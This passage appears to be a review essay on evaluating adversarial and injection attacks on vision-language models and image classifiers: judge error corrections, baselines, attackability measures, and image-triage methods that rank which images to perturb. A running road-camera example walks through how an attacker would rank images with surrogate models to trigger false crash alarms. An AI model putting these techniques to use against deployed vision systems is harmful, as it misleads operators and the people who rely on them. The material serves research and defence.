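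The program counted 66.4% of the answers as disrupted, and the language model rated 46.6% as substantially or completely changed. The language model found the exact phrase in 2 answers (0.030%), a partial match in 17 and a weak trace in 31, for a total of 50 answers (0.756%). *VisInject* describes the gap between disruption and injection as roughly ninetyfold, which is right for the program's count of disruption. Using the language model's ratings for both gives a gap of about sixtyfold.

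| Model | Pairs | Disrupted (program) | Disrupted (language model) | Any injection | Exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.907% | 0.091% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.952% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.565% | 0% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both exact matches were a web address that Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported as appearing in a screenshot. Injection was most common on a scanned bill (1.38%) and a screenshot of computer code (1.16%), and it never occurred on a screenshot of a chat. In a single test, the researchers uploaded one of the successful pictures to GPT-4o, which read the original code correctly, and its response mentioned distortion in the image.

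The zeros for BLIP-2 are better read as a failed baseline than as evidence of robustness. *VisInject* mostly treats them as immunity, and suggests that BLIP-2 may filter out the perturbation because it compresses each picture into just 32 vectors before the language model receives it. But according to the paper's appendix, BLIP-2 repeated the question for clean and altered pictures alike, and a model that ignores the picture can't be misled by it.

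The BLIP-2 pairs make up a third of the data, so they affect every average. Without them, the disruption rate rises from 66.4% to 99.5% as scored by the program and from 46.6% to 70% as scored by the language model, and the rate of any injection rises from 0.756% to 1.1%. They also explain a trend that *VisInject* attributes to using more surrogates. Disruption rises from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, but BLIP-2's share of the pairs falls from a half to a third to a quarter. Disruption among the other models was at least 99% in all three groups.

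A changed answer may not be evidence of a successful attack. The program counted every answer from Qwen2-VL-2B as disrupted, but the language model rated only 56.2% of them as substantially different, so many were little more than rewordings. Random noise can also change answers. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) applied random noise and changes in contrast to images that seven classifiers had all labelled correctly. Without any attack, about half of the images changed their label on at least one classifier. The size limit of 38/255 was generous, but it is still useful to compare any untargeted attack with how often random noise of the same size changes the answer.

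Zhao and colleagues also report a success rate and a separate keyword-matching rate for their attacks on commercial models. The stricter measure is the relevant one for the road attacker whenever the model answers freely, because nobody will be sent out in response to a garbled description.

### Images the model already gets wrong

Suppose the road authority's model raises a false alarm on 300 of the 10,000 quiet images before anyone has altered them. A random hundred would include about three of these. The top hundred in a ranking could include many more, because an image that already looks a little like a crash is likely to rank near the top. If 30 of the 85 apparent successes were alarms the model would have raised anyway, the attack caused only 55.

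The evaluator therefore has to run the model on the clean version of each selected image, because subtracting the average error rate of 3% would not be enough. Existing errors can then be removed before the attacker ranks anything, or left in and reported separately. Removing them gives a cleaner measure of the pattern, but it also helps the attacker somewhat, since an attacker who cannot query the victim model might otherwise use part of the budget on images the model already gets wrong. Leaving them in is closer to a real attack, as long as they don't count as successes.

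Errors that a model makes without any attack can account for a large part of a reported success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of text jailbreaks in which 31% to 52% of the supposedly harmful requests, depending on the model, succeeded without any jailbreak. Many of the requests were not actually harmful.

Removing images also changes which images the result applies to. When Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the images that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly, 19,025 remained, or about 38% of the original set. The excluded images may well be the ones an attack would have worked best on. Even within the filtered set, transfer rates could differ by up to 12.5% between two random samples of 1,000 images, so a paper needs to report how many images it excluded and which ones it used.

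### Errors by automated judges

A yes/no answer can be counted by a few lines of code. For free-form answers, researchers usually have a language model decide whether an attack succeeded, and such a judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some real successes, and it counts some failures as successes (false positives). Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect on the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

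where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed on two systems equally often, 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because it errs in different directions on the two, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare. Take an invented judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If an attack truly succeeds on 1% of images, the judge will report 5.85%, and about five in six of the successes it reports will be false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the equation for α,

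α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

and estimates the two error rates from a sample of answers that people have labelled. In the example, this recovers the true 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Unreliable judges are common, at least for text jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and reports that they found only 1,437 harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the same attack's success rate as 96.0% with a keyword check and 2.7% with a language model as the judge. Judges of image attacks may well do better, because whether a response reports a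 crash is a clearer question than whether it is harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks which generate many responses and keep the one the judge rates highest also collect the judge's false positives. A ranking trained on judged outcomes could similarly learn which images the judge tends to get wrong. The judge's average error rates may not hold for the images the attacker selected, so the labelled sample should come from those images.

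*VisInject* checked its judge on 110 pairs and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.77 for injection, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The labels it calls human came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and two language models may share the same mistakes. The judge produced no false positives in this sample, and *VisInject* concludes that its injection rates are, if anything, too low. But a judge with a false positive rate of 0.7% could easily make no errors in about 100 negative cases, and that rate would be enough to produce nearly all of the 50 reported injections. A person could check all 50 answers by reading them.

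### Comparing rates on selected images with rates on all images

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. In one published comparison they examine, a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the older one on a single response. An attack that works on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

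Choosing which images to attack can also change the success rate. The same pattern can succeed on 85% of the top 100 images and 20% of all 10,000. The 73–97% in *Image Triaging* therefore does not show that its patterns are stronger than those of Lu and colleagues, who measured 61.7% on GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues did not choose the easiest photographs, and they also used different models, targets and definitions of success. To compare two patterns fairly, a researcher would use the same images, victim model and attack budget for both, and rank the images for both or for neither. To compare two rankings, they would keep the pattern fixed.

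The same mistake can make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose the road authority retrains its model and the pattern now works on 10% of the images instead of 20%. The average success rate has halved, but 1,000 vulnerable images remain, ten times as many as the attacker needs. If the attacker can still use the ranking to find them, success at budget could stay at 85%.

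## Why some images are easier to attack than others

An attacker can rank images by how likely an attack on them is to succeed only if the vulnerable ones differ detectably from the rest beforehand. *Image Triaging* reports that vulnerability depends largely on the image itself. Several studies of image classifiers offer two main explanations, which are that some images lie close to the point where the model would change its answer and that some have such weak content that the perturbation's own features override it. Most of these studies computed a new perturbation for each image, so their results apply only indirectly to attacks that use one fixed perturbation against a vision-language model.

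### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class, and a decision boundary separates each region from its neighbours. An image close to a boundary needs only a small push to cross it. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, turn this into a measure. They define an image's attackability on a given model as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer:

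min |δ| such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

A smaller value means a more attackable image. Because people differ in how faint a change they can see, Raina and Gales set two thresholds. They call an image attackable if its value is below a strict threshold and robust if its value is above a much more generous one. Images in between are neither. An image is "universally attackable" if it is attackable on every model in a chosen set. This differs from the usage in "universal perturbation", which means a perturbation that works on many images.

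Suppose the road authority's model simply computes a weighted sum of an image's pixel values and reports no accident whenever the sum is above zero. Adding a fixed pattern then changes the sum by the same amount for every image. If the pattern lowers it by 4, an image with a sum of 3 causes a false alarm and one with a sum of 9 does not. In this simplified case, the attack's success depends only on the image's distance to the boundary, so ranking images by distance would perfectly predict which are easier to attack.

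In a deep network, the effect of the pattern also depends on the image. The same δ may push one image straight at the nearest boundary and another along it. If the smallest perturbation that changes the answer for an image is larger than ε, no pattern of size ε will work on it. If it is smaller, the attacker's pattern may still fail. In a targeted attack, the image also has to cross the boundary to the target answer. A photograph of a quiet road could lie close to "flooded street" and far from "crash".

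In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) point to two visible features that can put an image close to a boundary, a small main object and weak texture. Shrinking an object removes information that identifies it, and blurring removes fine detail, so both bring an image closer to being mistaken for something else. In their examples, the harps were mostly larger in photographs that resisted an attack than in those that did not. Murky underwater photographs of sturgeon were easier to attack than clear ones taken above the water.

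### When the pattern outweighs the image

The second explanation starts from the pattern. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) treats the image and the pattern as two separate inputs and measures how much each contributes to the output when they are added together. The researchers ran a classifier on the image alone, the pattern alone and the sum of the two, then compared the scores for all classes, not only the highest score. If the scores for the sum correlate more strongly with those for the pattern than with those for the image, the pattern has contributed more.

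The method was first tested on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the model's scores for the sum of the two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for the first and 0.19 with its scores for the second, and the model gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, the model gave the sum the label of one of its two photographs in 445 cases, and in 96% of those, that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

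Zhang, Benz and colleagues took a universal pattern meant to make VGG19, a convolutional classifier, label images as sea lions, and added it to a photograph. The classifier's scores for the altered photograph had a correlation close to zero with those for the clean one, and a much higher correlation with those for the pattern alone. When they added random noise instead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the correlation with the clean photograph was still 0.91. They conclude that a targeted universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that "images behave like noise" to it. An untargeted pattern dominated the photograph less. With perturbations made for a single image, the image dominated instead, since these work only in combination with that image.

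If images are mostly background noise to the pattern, the choice of photographs used to build it should matter little. Zhang, Benz and colleagues confirmed this on eight target classes. On VGG19, patterns built from the classifier's own training images succeeded on 71.6% of test images, compared with 68.8% for patterns built from MSCOCO.

But images can't be mere noise, because one of the sea lion patterns still failed on about 24% of the test images. Presumably these images had features strong enough to compete with the pattern's, but the correlations don't test this, because they compare an image with a pattern, not the images where the attack failed with those where it succeeded. Success also depends on the model. The features of a sea lion pattern built on VGG19 were dominant only for very similar models. The pattern succeeded on 75.6% of images with VGG19 and 44.5% with the closely related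 VGG16, but on no more than 0.02% with three other classifiers.

Liang and colleagues describe a similar contest in terms of detail. Much of the energy in adversarial perturbations is in fine and medium-scale detail, and an image with little such detail of its own has less to compete with the perturbation. Both this account and the one based on distance predict that small, faint objects are easy to attack, so confirming that prediction can't show which account is right.

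Universal perturbations also differ from per-image ones in ways that could change which images are vulnerable. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei et al., 2021) compared the two kinds on a ten-class classifier. When per-image perturbations were shifted by more than eight pixels, their success fell to the 10% expected by chance, whereas universal patterns still had some effect. When universal patterns were cut into patches, the most effective were those a person could recognise as part of the target, such as a bird's head. This suggests that the location of strong content in a photograph may matter, as well as its amount.

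### Learning attackability from attacked images

Finding the smallest perturbation for every image requires attacking every image, which an attacker can't do without the victim model. Raina and Gales therefore trained a detector to predict the result from the clean image. They used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and three classifiers of different designs as surrogates.

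For each surrogate, they used a simple one-step attack to measure the smallest successful perturbation for 10,000 images. Images that needed less than 0.05 counted as attackable, and those that needed more than 0.39 counted as robust. They then trained a small neural network for each surrogate to estimate the probability that an image is attackable from the surrogate's internal representation of the clean image. To predict whether an image is attackable on every model, they averaged the three probabilities and raised the average to a power of at least 1, because fewer images are attackable on every model as the number of models grows. Another set of networks predicted robustness in the same way.

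The victim was a fourth classifier, a wide residual network that was not used to train the detector. Raina and Gales compared the detector with a simpler method, which assumes that the images a model is least confident about are the most attackable. They tried this method with the victim's confidence and with the surrogates' average confidence. The table gives F1 scores for identifying images that are attackable, or robust, on all four models. F1 combines the share of flagged images that have the property with the share of images with the property that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

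| Property | Dataset | Victim's confidence | Surrogates' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

Raina and Gales conclude that confidence is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. Their results support this well for robust images. For attackable images, the detector does only slightly better than confidence, and on CIFAR-100 an attacker could do almost as well using the surrogates' confidence. The high F1 scores in the upper half of the table are also less impressive than they look, because F1 depends on how common the property is. If 70% of images are attackable, flagging every image already gives an F1 score of 0.82. F1 also measures a single cut-off through the whole collection,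 whereas an attacker who can perturb only 1% of the images cares about the very top of the ranking.

An attacker with a fixed pattern may benefit more from recognising robust images than vulnerable ones. The attacker can rule out an image if the smallest perturbation that succeeds on it is large, at least on the model where they measured it, but a small value doesn't guarantee that the fixed pattern will work.

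The detector couldn't find images that were attackable on the victim but on none of the surrogates. Its F1 score for these images was 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100, and using confidence instead did little better. Such images were rare, which is some evidence that different classifiers share many of their weak points.

Attackability also depended little on the method of attack. Raina and Gales ranked the images by smallest perturbation under their one-step attack and under five others, some of which work very differently. On each classifier, the rank correlation between the one-step attack and each of the others was at least 0.82. A detector trained only on the one-step attack also kept its lead when they measured attackability with a stronger iterative attack. All of these attacks can choose a new perturbation for each image, so the agreement may not extend to a universal perturbation.

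### Counting the pixels that matter

In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) use a measure of vulnerability that needs no trained detector. The attacker runs a surrogate model on the clean image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Each entry in the gradient shows how strongly a small change to one pixel value would affect the loss. The attacker replaces entries close to zero with zero, then calculates the percentage of zeros. Images with a low percentage tend to be more vulnerable.

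*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supplies the mathematics that makes this plausible. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where gⱼ is the gradient at pixel value j and δⱼ is the change there. An attacker who can choose every δⱼ between −ε and ε does best by matching its sign to that of gⱼ, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute sizes. Pixels with a zero gradient add nothing to the sum, so an image with many of them gives the attacker less to work with.

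Suppose image A has four pixels with gradients of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and image B has four with gradients of 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. The measure ranks A as more vulnerable because none of its gradients are zero, while 75% of B's are. This is correct for an attacker who tailors the perturbation to each image, since the loss can rise by 0.8ε on A but only 0.6ε on B. But a fixed pattern that adds ε to every pixel raises the loss more on B, by 0.6ε compared with 0.4ε on A, because A's second gradient is negative. Counting zeros also ignores the size of the other gradients, so it can mislead even about tailored attacks.

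Karunanayake and colleagues support the measure with a theoretical argument for a linear model and with tests on deep networks. Across all their datasets, the inputs with the fewest zeros were on average 34.5% more susceptible than randomly chosen ones. They also report that the measure transfers between models of different designs, which an attacker restricted to surrogates would need. Using it to filter inputs before a trial-and-error attack raised success rates, particularly when the size limit was small. Their complete method, which includes more than the filter, outperformed conventional surrogate-based attacks by 44.9% and conventional query-based attacks by 30.4%.

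### Object Texture Intensity

Both of these measures need a trained surrogate for the victim's task. Liang and colleagues argue that suitable models are often unavailable, for example in medical imaging, and that neither measure tells a person what makes an image vulnerable. Their own measure, Object Texture Intensity (OTI), adds up the strength of the edges inside the main object:

OTI(x) = (1/CHW) × ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁.

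Here C, H and W are the image's number of colour channels, height and width, so CHW is its number of pixel values. f ∗ x is the output of an edge filter applied to the image. The mask object(x) is 1 inside the main object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies it with the edge values element by element, which removes the background. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values. Images with a low OTI are easier to attack.

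The edge filter is the Sobel operator, which compares the brightness on opposite sides of each pixel. If the three neighbours to the left of a pixel all have a brightness of 50 and the three to the right all have 60, the filter gives the middle pair double weight and returns 10 + 2 × 10 + 10 = 40. In a greyscale image of 4 × 4 pixels, an object might cover four pixels with edge values of 40, 40, 20 and 0. These add up to 100, and dividing by the 16 pixels in the image gives an OTI of 6.25. If the object covered eight pixels with a value of 40 each, the OTI would be 320/16 = 20. Blurring this second image until its edges were half as strong would lower the OTI to 10. A busy background would not change the OTI of either image, because only edge values inside the object are added up.

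Liang and colleagues call the measure model-free because it uses neither the victim model nor a surrogate. But it needs the outline of the object, which for ordinary photographs they get from a neural network that finds the most eye-catching part of an image. This works on ImageNet because the eye-catching part is usually the object the label names. A photograph of an empty road may have no such object, and it's unclear what the outline should enclose when the question is about an accident that hasn't happened.

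They tested OTI on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They ranked the images, attacked the 10% ranked most attackable, and compared the success rate with that on randomly chosen images. Every attack used one or more surrogate models to compute a separate perturbation for each image and relied on it transferring to the victim models, which were all image classifiers. The perturbation size limit was 10/255 for untargeted attacks on undefended models and 16/255 for targeted attacks.

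| Attack | Surrogates | Victims | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 | Undefended | 13.39 points |
| Targeted | ResNet-50 | Undefended | 6.79 points |
| Untargeted, several surrogates at once | Three groups of three | Undefended | 13.55 points |
| Untargeted | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | 12.24 points |

The ranking helped almost as much even against adversarially trained models, which are trained on perturbed images to resist them. The gains are averages over several attacks and victim models, with each experiment run once. They are in percentage points, so the relative increase in successful attacks depends on the success rate with randomly chosen images.

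Some of the untargeted gain may come from images that the victim models already mislabelled, because the success rate that Liang and colleagues define for the ranking counts every altered image with a wrong label. Images with small, faint objects are hard to classify even without an attack. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of all clean images and 35% of those with a low OTI, these errors remain under attack, and the attack succeeds on 60% of the correctly labelled images in both groups. The measured success rates would be 68% and 74%, a gain of 6 points even though the correctly labelled images are equally easy to attack in both groups. Existing errors are less likely to explain the targeted result, since a model will rarely give the attacker's chosen label by accident.

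The remaining tests gave similar results. In trial-and-error attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, those with a low OTI needed smaller perturbations. The ranking also worked on 200 medical images in which the model had to outline polyps (growths in the gut). When Liang and colleagues tried object size and texture separately, each did better than random choice. Size was usually the better of the two, but OTI did better than either. Weak texture also makes an attack easier to notice, because noise is more visible in flat regions.

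### Whether success on a single image can be predicted

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given altered image will fool a given unseen model. They reason that an altered image transfers only if it lies across a decision boundary from the clean image in both the surrogate and the victim. The victim's boundaries depend on its training data, learning algorithm and random initial weights. An attacker may know the data and the algorithm but has no way of knowing the initial weights.

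They tested this by giving the attacker everything except those weights. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims with the same design and data, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and then on CIFAR-10. For each clean image, they made 100 different perturbations on the surrogate and recorded the share of victims that each one fooled. In another test, they replaced the MNIST victims with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The spreads in the table are standard deviations of the share of victims fooled.

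| Victims | Mean share fooled | Spread among perturbations of one image | Spread over all perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, MNIST | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Neural networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Random forests, MNIST | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

In all three cases, perturbations of the same image had much more similar results than perturbations of different images. On MNIST, perturbations of a few images transferred well to the neural networks, while those of most images hardly transferred at all. Katzir and Elovici take this as a sign that transfer is local and unreliable. But the same result would also be expected if the clean image largely determines how easy the attack is, and an attacker who could find the few images that transfer well would gain a great deal.

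Their other results are stronger evidence against a ranking based on surrogates. They trained two surrogates on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, and matching perturbations made on both had the same outcome in about 80% of cases. Most of the agreement came from perturbations that fooled no victim. Without these, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer. On MNIST, the correlation between success against neural networks and success against random forests was only 0.24.

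Prediction is harder in these tests than for an attacker who can choose among many images. Such an attacker benefits from knowing which images an attack will fail on, so the shared failures that Katzir and Elovici leave out are useful predictions. Their attack also stops very close to the surrogate's boundary, where a slight difference between two models can change the outcome. Neural networks also have less in common with random forests than with one another. Raina and Gales, who used only convolutional networks as surrogates and victim, predicted attackability on an unseen model more successfully.

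The two sides mostly measured different things. Liang and colleagues compared average success rates over thousands of images, and a ranking can raise an average by 13 points while leaving the outcome for any one image uncertain. Katzir and Elovici considered an attacker who alters one image, has one victim and needs near certainty. Their conclusion holds for that attacker, since even at 97%, the highest success at budget that *Image Triaging* reports, the chance that all of 100 independent attempts succeed is about 5%. The findings do conflict on how much an attacker can learn about an unfamiliar model from a surrogate. Karunanayake and colleagues report that their measure carries over between model designs, while Katzir and Elovici found little agreement even between near-identical surrogates.

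How much this uncertainty matters depends on what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails. Katzir and Elovici also consider airport face recognition, where a 20% chance of being caught would be unacceptable. In the road example, an altered image that fails to cause a false alarm gets the answer "no", as the clean image would have. The attacker can therefore fail many times without being noticed, unless someone is checking the images themselves.

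## Choosing which images to perturb from a known collection

An attacker who has copied all 10,000 road images before the attack can test them on surrogate models. They add the pattern to each image, ask the surrogates about accidents and note which images cause false alarms. None of these test images reach the road authority. Levy and colleagues used the results of such tests to rank images for attacks on image classifiers. Image triaging, the later method for vision-language models, uses the results to train a predictor that needs only the clean image.

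### Expected transferability

The attacker may know roughly what kind of model the victim is without knowing which one. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the victim as a random draw from F, the set of all models that fit what the attacker knows. The expected transferability of an altered image x′ is the probability that it fools a model drawn in this way:

S(x′) = P[f(x′) ≠ y], for f drawn at random from F,

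where y is the correct answer. Nobody can test every model in F, so the attacker takes M surrogates and uses the share that the image fools:

S(x′) ≈ (number of surrogates for which fⱼ(x′) ≠ y) / M.

The surrogate used to make the perturbation is not one of the M models, because its answer is weak evidence of how other models will answer. In one test, the altered images fooled the surrogate they were made on 98% of the time, but fooled a second network of the same design, trained on the same images, only about 20% of the time.

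Ranking altered images by the fraction of surrogates they fool is coarse. With ten surrogates, an image can have only eleven scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If 1,000 altered images fool all ten and the attacker can use only 100, all 1,000 tie for first place and the attacker has to choose among them at random, even though some are more likely than others to fool the victim. Adding surrogates would break some of the ties, but training one on ImageNet can take four days on ordinary hardware.

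Levy and colleagues replace the count with a heuristic score based on how confident each surrogate still is in the correct answer:

S(x′) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ [1 − pⱼ(y | x′)],

where pⱼ(y | x′) is the probability that surrogate j gives to y. Suppose two altered road images each cause a false alarm on three surrogates. For image A, the surrogates still give the correct answer "no" probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and for image B they give it 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. The count gives both images a score of 1. The heuristic gives A 0.60 and B 0.90, so B comes first. In a test with three ranking surrogates, the heuristic did better than the count, especially when the attacker used only the highest-ranked images.

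Levy and colleagues evaluate a ranking by its transferability at k, the share of the top k altered images that fool the victim model. This is the untargeted version of success at budget. They tested only untargeted attacks but note that the method extends to targeted ones, where the attacker would average the surrogates' probabilities for the target answer.

### How close the ranking comes to a perfect one

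Levy and colleagues tested the heuristic on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, about 30,000 chest X-rays and a set of 3,000 traffic signs in 58 classes. They used three convolutional networks and two transformers, and tried every pairing of surrogate and victim. They ranked the images using three further surrogates, which differed in design from the victim, except that those for a ViT victim included a ViT of another size. They removed images that the victim misclassified without an attack, then perturbed each remaining image separately, with ε set to 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other datasets.

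The table shows one pairing, with a small convolutional network (ResNet-18) as the surrogate and a transformer (Swin) as the victim. The ceiling is the success rate of a perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Random choice | Top 5% | Ceiling at 5% | Top 20% | Ceiling at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.6% | 95.1% | 100% | 74.8% | 98.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 28.2% | 91.6% | 100% | 79.4% | 100% |
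| CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 74.5% | 100% | 50.5% | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs | 2.6% | 36.8% | 52.6% | 13.0% | 13.0% |

In the 2024 journal version, Levy and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in success rate from about 20% for random choice to near the upper bound. That summary fits ImageNet well, where attacks on the top-ranked 5% of images succeeded between 93.4% and 100% of the time across all 25 pairings. It is less accurate for CIFAR-10, where the lowest rate for the top 5% was 61.4% and a perfect ranking would have reached 100%.

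The ranking partly succeeded on the traffic signs, although its results look poor. The attack worked on so few signs that even a perfect ranking would have reached a success rate of only 52.6% in the top 5%, and the top 20% of the actual ranking contained every vulnerable image. However, some of these results rest on very few images. With ViT as the surrogate, the reported rates for the top 5%, 10% and 20% are consistent with groups of 2, 5 and 11 images.

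These results seem to contradict Katzir and Elovici, who found that two nearly identical surrogates often disagreed about which perturbations transfer. Averaging over several surrogates is meant to address this by reducing the effect of any one surrogate's peculiar weaknesses on the score. The ranking also worked about equally well with three attacks, two that refine the perturbation over many steps and one that computes it in a single step.

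Levy and colleagues compared expected transferability with two simpler scores. One ranks images by how unsure the surrogate is about the clean image, and the other by how much random noise changes the surrogate's confidence. The simpler scores gave a useful ranking in only 45 of 100 combinations, and only for the top-ranked image. Both use one surrogate instead of three and don't use the altered image, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more. Raina and Gales's results suggest that the number of surrogates is important, because the average confidence of three surrogates on clean images was almost as good as their trained detector at finding attackable images. Image triaging also depends on clean images being informative.

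An attacker who has to use one particular image can rank perturbations instead of images. Levy and colleagues made 27 perturbations for each image and picked the highest-scoring one, but this helped less than choosing among images. An attacker who wants a universal pattern could make several and use the same score to choose one beforehand.

### Image triaging

To rank all 10,000 images by expected transferability, the road attacker would have to run every altered image through several vision-language models. *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* replaces those runs with a prediction from the clean image. The paper's abstract outlines the procedure and the main results but doesn't specify the surrogates, the image features or the type of predictor, so the notation below is only one simple way to write the procedure.

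The attacker starts with a separate set of training images, such as old footage from similar roads. They add δ to each one and put the question about accidents to the surrogates. For image i and surrogate j, they record sᵢⱼ = 1 if the altered image causes a false alarm that the clean image did not, and 0 otherwise. The average of these results,

rᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

is the share of surrogates on which the attack succeeded. The attacker then describes each clean image by a list of numbers, φ(xᵢ), and trains a predictor h so that h(φ(xᵢ)) is as close as possible to rᵢ.

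On the day of the attack, the attacker computes h(φ(x)) for each of the 10,000 new images, ranks them by this value, and adds δ to the top 100, without querying the victim model.

If prediction from clean images uses simple features, an attacker could compute them on a small device near the cameras, where running several vision-language models would be too slow. The prediction could be less accurate than a direct test because it misses effects that depend on the specific combination of image and pattern. It could also be more accurate, because a direct test on three surrogates gives each image one of only four possible counts, while the predictor learns from thousands of tests and can separate images that would otherwise tie. The abstract compares triaging only with random selection, so it doesn't show which ranking is better.

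*Image Triaging* reports success rates of up to 73–97% for six models and patterns from X-Transfer and AnyAttack, along with two findings about what the predictor learns.

Low-level image statistics accounted for most of the improvement over random choice. These are numbers computed from the pixels without recognising anything in the picture, such as average brightness, contrast or the amount of fine detail. For example, if random choice succeeded on 20% of images, the full predictor on 85%, and a predictor using only brightness and contrast on 75%, those two statistics would account for 55 of the 65 percentage points gained.

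The attacker would still need to use the surrogates to learn how each statistic relates to an attack's success. A dark, foggy image may be easy to attack because it has little content to interfere with the pattern. But a pixel with a value of 5 can't be lowered by 12, so part of the pattern is lost in very dark areas. The surrogate results would show which effect is stronger.

Brightness could also predict vulnerability without causing it. If most of the vulnerable images came from one camera at night, a predictor could find them by their brightness even if darkness had nothing to do with the attack. The predictor would still be useful to an attacker as long as the new images came from the same cameras, but it could mislead anyone trying to learn why images are vulnerable. Testing it on cameras absent from its training set would help to show whether brightness itself matters.

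*Image Triaging* also found that a predictor trained on attacks with one method worked almost as well on attacks with the other. It takes this as evidence that vulnerability depends largely on the image and that different attacks exploit the same weak points. The two methods, X-Transfer and AnyAttack, build their patterns in very different ways, which supports this interpretation. But both use CLIP encoders as surrogates, so the images vulnerable to both may be those that CLIP-like encoders represent poorly.

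The two patterns may also have worked on the same images because both aimed at the same answer. A quiet road with a car stopped at an odd angle already looks somewhat like an accident, so a smaller push is enough to make the model answer "accident". A pattern aimed at "flooded street" would be a better test. If it worked on the same quiet images as the accident pattern, the weakness would lie in the images themselves rather than in their resemblance to accidents.

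### Why the gains look so large

Object Texture Intensity, the texture measure of Liang and colleagues, improved triaging much less than these success rates might suggest. The table compares its gains with those from expected transferability on ImageNet, using the same iterative attack as the previous table.

| Ranking | Information used | Perturbation | Images attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
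| Object Texture Intensity | Size and texture of the main object | One per image | 10% | 13.4 points above random (untargeted) |
| Expected transferability | Surrogates' answers to the altered image | One per image | 10% | 39 to 71 points above random (untargeted) |
| Image triaging | Features of the clean image | Universal | 1% | Up to 73–97% success (targeted) |

The last row gives success rates, while the others give gains. The abstract of *Image Triaging* gives no success rate for random images, so the gain from triaging is unknown. If the patterns worked on 60% of random images, the gain would be 13 to 37 points, and the lower end would match the gain from texture.

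The smaller attack budget also raises the success rate. In the ImageNet pairing above, the rate rose from 74.8% for the top 20% of images to 88.0% for the top 10% and 95.1% for the top 5%. Attacking only the top 1% could add a few more points. But the budget can't explain why expected transferability gained so much more than texture, since both figures are for the top 10%.

Those two methods also used a separate perturbation for each image, so a large gain doesn't require a universal pattern. A universal pattern might still help, because when an attack computes a new perturbation for each image, some of the differences in success come from how well each computation went, which can't be predicted from a ranking of clean images. With a fixed pattern, all the differences on a given victim come from the images.

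The most obvious reason for the gap between expected transferability and texture is that Levy and colleagues used more information. Their score uses several models' responses to the altered image, whereas the texture measure is a fixed formula that involves no attack. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the size limit and the removal of misclassified images, so this comparison isn't exact either.

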